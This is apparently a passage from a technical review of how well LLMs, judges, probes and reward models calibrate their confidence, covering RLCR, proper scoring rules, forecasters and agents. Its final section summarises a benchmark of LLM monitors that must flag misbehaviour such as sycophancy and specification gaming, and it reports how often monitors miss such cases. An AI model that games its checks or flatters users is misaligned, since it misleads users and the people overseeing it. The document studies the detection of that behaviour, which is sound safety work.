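The ECE is high because the model usually reaches an answer during its reasoning, so every token is almost certain by the time it writes the answer. The average answer probability was about 0.99 (accuracy of 0.63 plus ECE of 0.36), but small differences just below 1 still partly separated right answers from wrong ones. The written confidence had nearly the same ECE on the same answers, 0.37, but its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.72 for the answer probability. A strictly increasing correction could lower the answer probabilities to better match how often the answers are right, without changing the AUROC.

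The answer probability didn't rank answers well everywhere. Its AUROC averaged 0.60 across the new question sets, and for a model trained on mathematics it was 0.52 on mathematics problems.

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

In Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and its confidence. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the confidence in either case. With the Brier loss alone, the model could score perfectly by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, and the reward for being right removes that incentive. They trained with GRPO but left out its division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

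| | AUROC, HotpotQA | Brier, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, new sets | Brier, new sets | ECE, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, written confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

RLCR improved both ranking and calibration, and its accuracy of 62.1% was close to RLVR's. The answer probability had a higher AUROC on HotpotQA, but the difference may be due to chance, since both values have a margin of error of 0.04.

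Most of the fall in the Brier score came from calibration. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.621 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.235. Learning only its own accuracy would therefore have lowered the model's Brier score from RLVR's 0.37 to 0.235. The further drop of about 0.025, to RLCR's 0.21, requires the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

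Another of their experiments came close to that constant. They started from the RLVR model, rewarded it with the Brier score alone and trained only the analysis and the confidence, so that the reward would not push it towards worse answers. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08 and the Brier score fell to 0.24, but AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Damani and colleagues suggest that the RLVR model may be a poor starting point for further RL, and that learning to answer and learning to state confidence may help each other.

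The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below RLVR's. Replacing the Brier score with the log loss in the reward gave slightly worse results, with an AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.07.

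RLCR also improved both measures with two other starting models, though the AUROC gains on HotpotQA were smaller. For OLMo-2-7B, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.58 and ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.09. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58 and ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.23. Tan and colleagues used the same reward to train a smaller Qwen model on mathematics problems and also got well-calibrated confidence. When they rewarded only correctness, the model was overconfident.

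### Mathematics and a supervised warm-up

In a second set of experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The analyses the model wrote after RLCR training were often generic, with little reference to the steps of the solution, so the researchers tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning before the RL. They took the untrained model's solutions to 500 problems, had DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, write an analysis of each solution, and trained the model on these examples, which contained no confidence scores.

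| | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, new sets | AUROC, new sets | ECE, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Supervised warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

As before, RLVR lowered ECE on the training task because accuracy rose, but raised it elsewhere. The warm-up improved ranking much more than calibration on mathematics, raising AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowering ECE only from 0.10 to 0.08.

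It also lowered accuracy on the new question sets. The model often worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. After the team added an instruction against this, accuracy recovered to 49.8%, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62 and ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21, bringing both closer to the values for plain RLCR. Some of the apparent gain on the new sets may therefore have come from the misplaced numbers, perhaps because such answers are easy to recognise as wrong.

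### A case where AUROC rose and calibration got worse

CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is an exception to the averages over the six new question sets. The untrained model already answered 88.6% of the questions correctly. The table gives results for the models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA.

| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
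| Before training | 88.6% | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| RLVR | 90.8% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| RLCR | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

RLCR raised AUROC by 0.11, but ECE also rose, from 0 to 0.30, as did the Brier score. The change in AUROC is probably real, because the 95% intervals, 0.57 to 0.67 and 0.67 to 0.79, meet only at 0.67. The change in ECE is far too large to be chance. A constant confidence of 0.913 would have had a Brier score of 0.08, less than half of RLCR's.

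The error was underconfidence, although people usually worry that RL will make models overconfident. An ECE of 0.30 at an accuracy of 91.3% implies an average confidence of about 0.61. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, RLCR was right only 12.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, which implies an average confidence of about 0.46. Average confidence therefore differed by about 15 percentage points between the two sets, while accuracy differed by 79. A plausible reason is that the model learned during training that about half of its answers were right, then adjusted too little when the questions were much easier or harder. On TriviaQA, where its accuracy was 60.8%, ECE was only 0.06.

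The same change occurred on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although ECE barely moved, from 0.22 before training to 0.20 after RLCR. The trained model answered 86.3% of the problems correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.14 of its ECE. At least some of the rest must be underconfidence.

Damani and colleagues point out that RLVR's low ECE on CommonsenseQA is a coincidence, because RLVR states high confidence on every set and high confidence happened to be right on this one. The same may be partly true of the untrained model, which was very overconfident on most of the other sets. It had a perfect ECE on CommonsenseQA, but that doesn't show that its confidence could be trusted on another set.

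### Separate judges for the same answers

Damani and colleagues also trained two judges, as this reference uses the term. Each was a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B that read the RLVR model's solutions and predicted whether the answer was right. They trained both on labelled HotpotQA answers, one with the log loss and the other with the Brier loss. All three scores in the table refer to the same answers, so they have the same labels.

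| Score for the RLVR model's answers | HotpotQA (63% right) | SimpleQA (12% right) | GSM8K (80% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own written confidence | AUROC 0.50, ECE 0.37 | AUROC 0.50, ECE 0.88 | AUROC 0.50, ECE 0.20 |
| Judge trained with log loss | AUROC 0.66, ECE 0.07 | AUROC 0.48, ECE 0.64 | AUROC 0.57, ECE 0.07 |
| Judge trained with Brier loss | AUROC 0.65, ECE 0.09 | AUROC 0.60, ECE 0.06 | AUROC 0.66, ECE 0.63 |

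The two judges were almost equally good on the kind of question they were trained on, but their calibration differed widely on the new sets. The Brier judge had the better AUROC on GSM8K, but its ECE was nine times that of the log-loss judge. Its ECE of 0.63 and Brier score of 0.55 are about what a judge would get by giving every answer a score of 0.17 when 80% of the answers were right. The Brier judge had the lower ECE on SimpleQA, because most answers there were wrong and low scores were appropriate.

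Neither loss was better overall, though the log-loss judge had a lower average ECE on the six new sets (0.24, against 0.33 for the Brier judge). Both losses are strictly proper, but that only guarantees that the true probabilities get the best expected score on the population the training data came from.

For the models trained on mathematics, the two judges had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.67 for RLCR's own confidence. All three had an ECE of 0.10, so a developer choosing by ECE alone would have had no reason to prefer the judges.

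### Five scoring rules for one forecaster

An LLM forecaster, like an LLM judge, can't affect the labels it is scored against. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to predict news events. A typical question was whether US consumer prices in March 2026 would be at least 4% higher than a year earlier. The model saw only news from before a cut-off date, and the labels came from later news.

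They trained one version with each of five strictly proper scoring rules as the reward, using 7,076 questions and leaving out GRPO's division. Two of the rules, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), belong to the family of Buja and colleagues. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, around 0.2 on average, and Beta(8,8) on thresholds near 0.5. Each model answered the 965 test questions five times, and 28.5% of the questions had a positive outcome.

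| Reward | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.725 | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Logarithmic | 0.741 | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Brier | 0.751 | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Spherical | 0.735 | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.737 | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.737 | 0.095 | 0.173 |

Training with each of the five rewards improved all three measures. The fall in the Brier score is clearly more than chance, since the 95% interval for the improvement excludes zero for every reward. The AUROC gains, which range from 0.010 to 0.026, are less certain. With about 275 positive and 690 negative outcomes, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, though the standard error of the difference between two models is smaller when both answer the same questions.

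The two beta rewards gave almost the same AUROC, 0.7372 and 0.7366, but ECE was twice as high with Beta(8,8) as with Beta(2,8). Beta(8,8) hardly penalises errors far from 0.5, and most of these events were unlikely, so one would expect it to do worse here. The match in AUROC depends partly on how the models were evaluated. With one answer per question instead of five, AUROC was 0.744 for Beta(2,8) and 0.726 for Beta(8,8), and the gap in ECE remained.

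Turtel and colleagues trained each of these versions only once, so some of the differences may come from randomness in training. They repeated the training with the logarithmic and Brier rewards three times each.

| Reward, three runs each | AUROC, mean | AUROC, range | ECE, mean | ECE, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.740 | 0.735–0.743 | 0.043 | 0.031–0.063 |
| Brier | 0.740 | 0.733–0.752 | 0.066 | 0.059–0.073 |

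The Brier reward's lead in AUROC disappeared when training was repeated. Its three runs differed in AUROC by more than the five scoring rules had in the first table. All six runs still had a higher AUROC and a lower ECE than the untrained model, so the joint improvement doesn't depend on a lucky run. The logarithmic reward had the lower average ECE, but its worst run had a higher ECE than the Brier reward's best run. The gap of 0.05 between the two beta rewards is larger than the spread among the Brier runs or among the logarithmic runs, but nobody has repeated the beta runs.

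Answer length also varied with the reward, averaging 363 tokens with the spherical reward and 2,692 with Beta(8,8). Comparing the rewards therefore also means comparing different amounts of computation.

Less random variation in the forecasts could explain much of the gain in AUROC. Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model raised its AUROC from 0.725 to 0.742, about the same as a single forecast from the model trained with the logarithmic reward. But the untrained model's ECE stayed at 0.107, so taking the median achieved almost none of the improvement in calibration that training did. When the median of five forecasts was used for every model, training still raised AUROC, to 0.752 with the logarithmic reward and 0.771 with the Brier reward.

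Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each fall in the Brier score came from less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), more information about the outcome and less noise. With the Brier reward, lower bias reduced the untrained model's score by 5.8%, more information by 3.7% and less noise by 0.4%. With the logarithmic reward, the reductions were 6.1%, 1.3% and 2.6%. Lower bias contributed the most for every reward, though only slightly so for Beta(8,8). The untrained model's forecasts were less concentrated at low probabilities, and much of what the training achieved was teaching the model that most of these events don't happen.

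### Agents that predict their own failure

Learning the base rate played an even larger part in a study of agents. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. At every step, the agent wrote its next action and its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Each step's label was the attempt's final outcome.

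All four versions of the reward combined task success with a Brier term and a bonus that pulled the confidences either towards 0.5 or away from the average for the same task. Two of them, the balanced versions, gave successes and failures equal total weight. A control version rewarded only task success and, by a small amount, writing the confidence in the right format. In the table, AUROC covers the first three steps of each attempt, and ECE and the Brier score cover all steps.

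| Version | AUROC, first three steps | ECE, all steps | Brier score, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.689 | 0.419 | 0.250 |
| Control | 0.708 | 0.429 | 0.253 |
| Brier, pulled towards 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.115 | 0.052 |
| Balanced Brier | 0.765 | 0.114 | 0.054 |
| Brier, pulled apart | 0.790 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Balanced Brier, pulled apart | 0.737 | 0.053 | 0.047 |

All four versions improved on every measure, while the control changed little. But Hathidara attributes much of the improvement in ECE and the Brier score to learning the base rate. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts had more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt. Average confidence was 0.475 before training and between 0.08 and 0.16 afterwards. Always reporting a confidence of 0.057 would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, which is as good as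 the balanced Brier version and only slightly worse than the other three trained versions. The fall in the Brier score from 0.250 to about 0.05 is therefore no evidence that the agent can tell a promising attempt from a hopeless one.

The first three steps are a fairer test, because 20.1% of them belonged to successful attempts. A constant confidence of 20.1% would have a Brier score of 0.161. The untrained agent scored 0.229 and the trained versions scored between 0.137 and 0.157, so the trained versions' confidence contained some information beyond the base rate. The AUROC gains support this, because a constant confidence can't raise AUROC. The success rate among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence also rose, from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% afterwards.

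Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. This within-task AUROC did not improve for any version, although few tasks had mixed outcomes, so the margins of error are wide. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, and did so sooner, but it had not become better at recognising which attempts were going wrong. Pooled AUROC combines the two. In a second text game, TextWorld, within-task AUROC did improve by 0.07 during the first three steps. Hathidara trained each version on the live games only once.

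A reward chosen for its AUROC may not encourage calibration. In experiments on recorded attempts on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, six rewards led to AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping margins of error. The Brier score reached 0.86, and two rewards that don't encourage calibration did about as well. The plain distance between confidence and label, which isn't a proper scoring rule, reached 0.84, and a reward based only on the order of the confidences reached 0.85.

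### A lower Brier score from better ranking

In the agent study, most of the Brier gain could have come without better ranking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. They trained linear probes on the activations of two LLMs to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The LLMs didn't change, so the study compares two training sets for a probe rather than a model before and after fine-tuning.

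Both training sets contained the same questions. In one, each unanswerable question kept its original passage, which covered a related topic but didn't contain the answer. In the other, those passages were blank. The team then recalibrated both probes on the same labelled examples, all with their original passages, and tested them on new ones. The table gives the results for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Half the test questions were answerable.

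| LLM | Negative examples | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Blank passage | 0.923 | 0.106 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original passage | 0.947 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Blank passage | 0.904 | 0.121 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original passage | 0.934 | 0.099 |

Zhang and colleagues split the Brier scores with the CORP method. For Qwen, the discrimination term was 0.152 with blank passages and 0.167 with original ones, a gain of 0.015. Miscalibration differed by only 0.002. Almost all of the fall in the Brier score therefore came from better ranking, as expected when both probes have had the same recalibration. Discrimination also accounted for most of the gain for Gemma and on a second dataset, RepLiQA.

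Keeping the original passages didn't always help. When a simpler kind of probe on Gemma was combined with a score from the LLM's output, blank passages gave a slightly lower (better) Brier score. On RepLiQA, a classifier that saw only the number of words in the question and passage also did much better when its training data kept the original passages, so the gain there doesn't require understanding the text.

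A separate experiment shows that a score can rank examples well and still misclassify many of them at a fixed threshold. Zhang and colleagues built short scenarios with either relevant evidence or an irrelevant sentence, and trained probes to detect the evidence. Within each new scenario, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of 1.000. But at the threshold chosen on the training examples, its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was only 64%. Choosing the threshold on other scenarios raised this to 90%.

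### The cases sorted by direction

The table sorts the comparisons by what happened to AUROC and to calibration. It includes three from earlier sections.

| | Calibration improved | Calibration got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **AUROC rose** | RLCR on HotpotQA, on mathematics and on average over new question sets (Damani and colleagues); all five rewards (Turtel and colleagues); all four calibration rewards (Hathidara); supervised fine-tuning with the Brier loss (Li and colleagues) | RLCR on CommonsenseQA; the Brier judge on GSM8K, compared with the RLVR model's own confidence (Damani and colleagues); breast-cancer models trained on rebalanced data (Pilgram and colleagues) |
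| **AUROC fell** | RLVR on HotpotQA and on mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | RLVR on average over new question sets (Damani and colleagues); GRPO with the division, compared with GRPO without it (Bereket and Leskovec) |

The only clear examples of RL raising AUROC while making calibration worse are on CommonsenseQA. One is RLCR after training on HotpotQA, and the other is the version with the supervised warm-up and RL on mathematics. The second model's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.73 and its ECE from 0 to 0.25, but its accuracy also fell by 11 percentage points, so the labels marking its answers right or wrong changed a lot. In both cases the model rated its own answers to a kind of question it hadn't trained on, and the untrained model happened to be perfectly calibrated on those questions.

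Qwen3-8B is nearly a third example of AUROC improving while calibration got worse. After RLVR, its average AUROC on the new question sets rose from 0.59 to 0.62 and its ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.29, but a change of 0.01 in ECE is too small to count.

The forecasting models are not an example of AUROC rising while calibration worsens. Turtel and colleagues' models improved on both measures. Ye and colleagues' models lost calibration when trained with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, but there is no evidence that they ranked events better.

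AUROC and calibration both improved in every one of these RL studies that left out the division, when developers rewarded calibration and tested on the same kind of case. Calibration got worse when the test questions differed from those used in training, and AUROC did not reveal the loss. RLCR had a higher AUROC on CommonsenseQA than on HotpotQA (0.73 compared with 0.69), but its ECE was ten times as high.

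## Judges and monitors trained or corrected for calibration

Most of the models above rated their own answers or forecast events. There is less evidence about models that judge other systems' outputs, but Radharapu and colleagues tested three judges before and after RL. The trained versions belong to the J1 family, which was trained with RLVR to reason before giving a verdict. On JudgeBench, the judge has to pick the correct response in each of 620 pairs. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The table shows each judge's written confidence and the output of a probe on its activations.

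| Judge on JudgeBench | Accuracy | AUROC, written | AUROC, probe | ECE, written | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before RL | 54.9% | 0.468 | 0.524 | 0.188 | 0.119 |
| Llama 8B, after RL | 54.9% | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.263 | 0.135 |
| Llama 70B, before RL | 64.4% | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, after RL | 66.9% | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.155 | 0.074 |
| Qwen 32B, before RL | 79.7% | 0.692 | 0.712 | 0.107 | 0.059 |
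| Qwen 32B, after RL | 77.6% | 0.689 | 0.691 | 0.113 | 0.048 |

After RL, the 8B judge's written confidence had a higher AUROC but a worse ECE. Accuracy didn't change, so if the judge was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from about 0.74 to 0.81. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gain is borderline statistically significant, and neither value is far from 0.5. The 70B judge's scores changed in the same direction but by less, and the Qwen judge's hardly changed.

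On the easier RewardBench, the 8B judge's confidence rose by a similar amount, but its accuracy also rose, from 74.3% to 84.4%, so ECE fell from 0.038 to 0.007. A developer who tested only on RewardBench would have concluded that RL improved calibration.

### Probes trained with a Brier loss

After the judge has written its reasoning, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations in one of the judge's middle layers. Radharapu and colleagues trained each probe with the Brier loss on 4,000 labelled verdicts, half about correctness and half about human preferences, and left the judges' weights unchanged. They clipped the weighted sum to between 0 and 1, since it can fall outside that range. They also told the judges to mention any doubts in their reasoning, which gave the probe hedging phrases to use.

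They compared the probe with written confidence and with two methods that run the judge ten times and measure how often its verdicts agree. More than ten runs brought little improvement. The probe needs only one run, so it takes about a tenth of the compute.

The main measure of calibration was the Kuiper statistic, which requires no bins. It is computed by sorting verdicts by confidence and keeping a running total of the differences between label and confidence, each multiplied by the confidence so that errors at high confidence count more. The statistic is the range of this total divided by the number of verdicts. On new correctness judgments from the benchmark used for training, it was between 0.017 and 0.047 for the probes on the six judges in the table, compared with 0.076 to 0.219 for written confidence.

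None of the six probes was trained on JudgeBench, but all had a lower ECE there than written confidence. They ranked verdicts only slightly better. For the untrained 70B judge, the probe cut ECE from 0.145 to 0.077, while AUROC rose only from 0.580 to 0.581. The probe mostly corrected how high the confidence was, so it would be of little help in choosing which verdicts to check.

On RewardBench, the probes had a higher ECE than written confidence for all six judges. Accuracy averaged 86% there, compared with 58% to 79% on the parts of the training benchmark. The probes were underconfident on these easier cases, as RLCR was on CommonsenseQA. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable where false positives have serious consequences. This argument doesn't hold for a monitor, because low confidence in a verdict of "did not misbehave" means a higher score for misbehaviour. If the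 verdict is right 95% of the time but the probe gives it a confidence of 0.7, an innocent transcript gets a score of 0.3 instead of 0.05, which could cause more false alarms.

Radharapu and colleagues also compared training losses. For the untrained 70B judge, the probe trained with the Brier loss had an ECE of 0.062 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.218 for the probe trained with the log loss. On RewardBench the log loss did better, with 0.065 against 0.120. The comparison may be unfair to the log loss, which trains a probe to output log-odds. Log-odds of 0.85, for example, correspond to a probability of 0.70. The researchers describe clipping their probes' outputs and using them directly as confidences. If they did this with the log-loss probe, its confidences would be wrong even if it had learned the right probabilities.

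A probe also requires access to the judge's activations and a set of labelled verdicts, and a developer who retrains the judge may have to retrain the probe.

### A calibrated judge as the reward for another model

When a judge supplies the reward for RL, the cases it scores change during training because the model being trained, called the policy, changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured whether a judge of mathematics answers stayed calibrated as the policy changed.

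Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge is a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained to choose among named options. An added output layer turns the activations at the last token into a probability for each option, so the judge writes no text. It was trained on general decisions rather than reward-model data. For each answer, they asked the judge whether the final result was correct, once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" first. They averaged the two probabilities to cancel any bias towards one position.

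They then corrected the average with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. They fitted both numbers on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept them fixed during RL. The correction turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.85 and 0.50 into 0.36.

The researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the policy for 100 steps, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The judge never saw the reference answers, but they recorded whether each of the policy's 25,600 answers was right. In a second run, the reward came from the original Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers took its probabilities from the option tokens and corrected them in the same way.

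| Judge, during RL | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for decisions | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.956 |
| Original model | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.943 |

Both policies started from the same model, but each judge scored the answers of the policy it was training, so the two sets of answers differ. The trained judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of right answers for all 100 steps. The original model's average was 0.09 to 0.13 too low. Neither judge became overconfident as the policy changed.

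In another experiment, calibration got worse on difficult problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy on 1,758 problems that it had originally solved in at most three of eight attempts. The trained judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were right. AUROC was still 0.89. ECE was 0.11, the same as the gap between average probability and accuracy, so nearly all of the miscalibration was overconfidence.

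A change in the base rate of correct answers could explain both results. Of the answers used for Platt scaling, 36% were right. On the full set of problems, the policy was probably right more than half the time, and the judge's scores were too low. On the difficult problems, the policy was right less than 36% of the time, and the scores were too high. Agnihotri and Kapoor also attribute the errors to the fixed correction, and suggest refitting it on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems.

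The correction fitted on mathematics did carry over to some other kinds of question. The table gives ECE before and after the correction for the same four models' answers in five subjects.

| Subject | Trained judge, before | Trained judge, after | Original model, before | Original model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
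| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The correction helped the original model only in mathematics. The trained judge improved in all five subjects but remained overconfident about code, where only 74% of answers with an uncorrected score above 0.9 were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that reads code without running it can miss the unusual inputs that make the code fail.

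The policy improved about as much with the trained judge's reward as with a reward based on the reference answers. In the main experiment, its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the judge and to 76.9% with the reference answers. A random reward led to 72.8%, so RL alone doesn't explain the gain. With the original model as judge, accuracy reached 75.5%. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so the better-calibrated judge didn't clearly produce a better policy. Each result comes from a single training run.

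GRPO can cancel out much of a judge's miscalibration. It subtracts the group's mean reward, so a judge that scored every answer to a problem 0.1 too low would give the same advantages as one with correct scores. There was also little to learn from either judge in the 57% of groups where all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Calibration matters more to someone who compares scores with a fixed threshold, because a constant error then changes which cases they flag.

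### Bradley–Terry scores

Many reward models give each response a single number s that can take any value. Developers usually train them on pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Only the difference between the scores affects the result. Scores of 3 and 1 give A a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of −1 and −3. Putting A's score alone through the same function gives 0.95 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Training on pairs doesn't determine which is right, because adding the same number to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. That number can differ between prompts, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

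Preference also differs from correctness. If both responses are wrong, one is still preferred, and the model learns to score it higher.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the problem with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. When they converted its single scores to probabilities in this way, the probabilities were about 0.90 where only 47% of answers were right, and ECE was 0.455. Platt scaling with 100 labels lowered ECE to 0.073. They gave their trained judge and the original Qwen model the same number of labels.

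| After Platt scaling with 100 labels | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 0.058 | 0.809 | 0.184 |
| Original Qwen model | 0.059 | 0.709 | 0.222 |
| Skywork reward model | 0.073 | 0.708 | 0.217 |

The trained judge and the original model had almost the same ECE, although the trained judge separated right from wrong answers much better. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore compare judges by proper scoring rules rather than by ECE.

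On RM-Bench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, the Skywork model had a Brier score of 0.079 and the trained judge had 0.160. Adding the same number to both Skywork scores doesn't change their difference, so the difference can give a good probability of preference even though neither score is a probability of correctness.

### The margin between two verdicts

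A judge that chooses between responses A and B by writing one token also gives each choice a probability. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, use the margin between the two log-probabilities,

margin = | ln P(A) − ln P(B) |,

to decide when a judge should think again. The judge, a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, first writes a verdict without reasoning. If the margin is at least 5, which means that one verdict is about 148 times as likely as the other, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge compares the responses in writing and gives a second verdict.

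The untuned model's accuracy rose steadily with the margin on three sets of training pairs. The table shows the finished judge's accuracy on three benchmarks.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Second look below a margin of 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| Second look every time | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |

The threshold kept most of the benefit of reconsidering while letting the judge skip it in clear cases. This requires a margin that ranks verdicts well, with the lowest margins on those most likely to be wrong, but the margin doesn't have to be calibrated. A margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but even if such verdicts were right only 75% of the time, a developer could find a suitable threshold by trying several.

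The margins became smaller during training, although a 0/1 reward for the verdict normally pushes its probability towards 0 or 1. One possible reason is that the RL reward applied only to the final verdict, not the first. Zhu and colleagues trained on two copies of each pair, with the first verdict set to A in one and B in the other. Smaller margins aren't necessarily better calibrated, and testing this would require comparing them with the trained judge's accuracy.

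### A reward that combines ranking and ratings

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for English and Indian languages built on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model. The judge reads two responses, writes out its reasoning, rates the helpfulness of each, and then ranks them without ties, indicating how much better one is than the other. Another model, Gemini Flash, provided the preference labels for the Indian-language pairs.

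The reward for choosing the better response is 4. A calibration term subtracts

1.2 × H₁.₅(ranking error) + 0.6 × [H₁(error in rating 1) + H₁(error in rating 2)],

where each error is the distance from the labelled value. H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. There is a further penalty of 0.5 if the ratings contradict the ranking. An output with no readable verdict gets −8, while the reward for a readable one can't fall below −6 before a small adjustment for the balance of rankings in the batch.

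In 78% of groups, all the sampled outputs chose the same response. Either all of them earned the 4 points or none did, so subtracting the group's mean removes the ranking reward. The calibration term can still differ between outputs. Suppose four outputs all choose the better response and rate both responses correctly, but their ranking errors are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The Huber losses are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.875, so the rewards are 4, 3.4, 3.4 and 1.75. After subtracting the mean, the advantages are about 0.86, 0.26, 0.26 and −1.39, so training favours the outputs closest to the label.

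Raj and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing would magnify small differences in the calibration term. In a group of two, for example, the penalty is only 0.3 for a rating that is wrong by one point and at least 4 for choosing the wrong response, but after division the two errors would count equally.

The judge was right in 90.8% of RM-Bench comparisons, while a much larger judge with 235 billion parameters was right in 87.3%. Calibration, as Raj and colleagues define it, kept improving during training after accuracy levelled off. But their calibration term measures how close the ratings are to the labelled ratings, so it doesn't show whether the judge can estimate how likely its verdict is to be right.

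They also added a term to make the judge give each ranking about as often as it appears in the labels. This cut the total variation distance between the two distributions (the share of rankings one would have to change to make them match) from 0.327 to 0.083 without lowering accuracy. Matching overall frequencies is like the loosest sense of calibration, since a judge could match them and still assign the rankings to the wrong pairs.

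### Monitors of misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 LLMs as monitors. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs, each with one example of misbehaviour and one benign response. The misbehaviour includes harmful or insecure output, sycophancy (such as agreeing with a user's mistaken hint) and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how a task is checked).

The monitors gave a yes/no verdict. The miss rate, the share of misbehaviour they didn't flag, ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with a lower miss rate tended to have a higher false-positive rate (correlation −0.54). Part of this variation may reflect how readily each model flags a case rather than how well it separates the cases. Similarly, when asked to quote evidence, monitors missed fewer cases of harmful and insecure output but raised more false alarms.

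A yes/no verdict gives only one point on the ROC curve between the two corners. The area under the resulting lines is

AUROC = 1 − (miss rate + false-positive rate) / 2.

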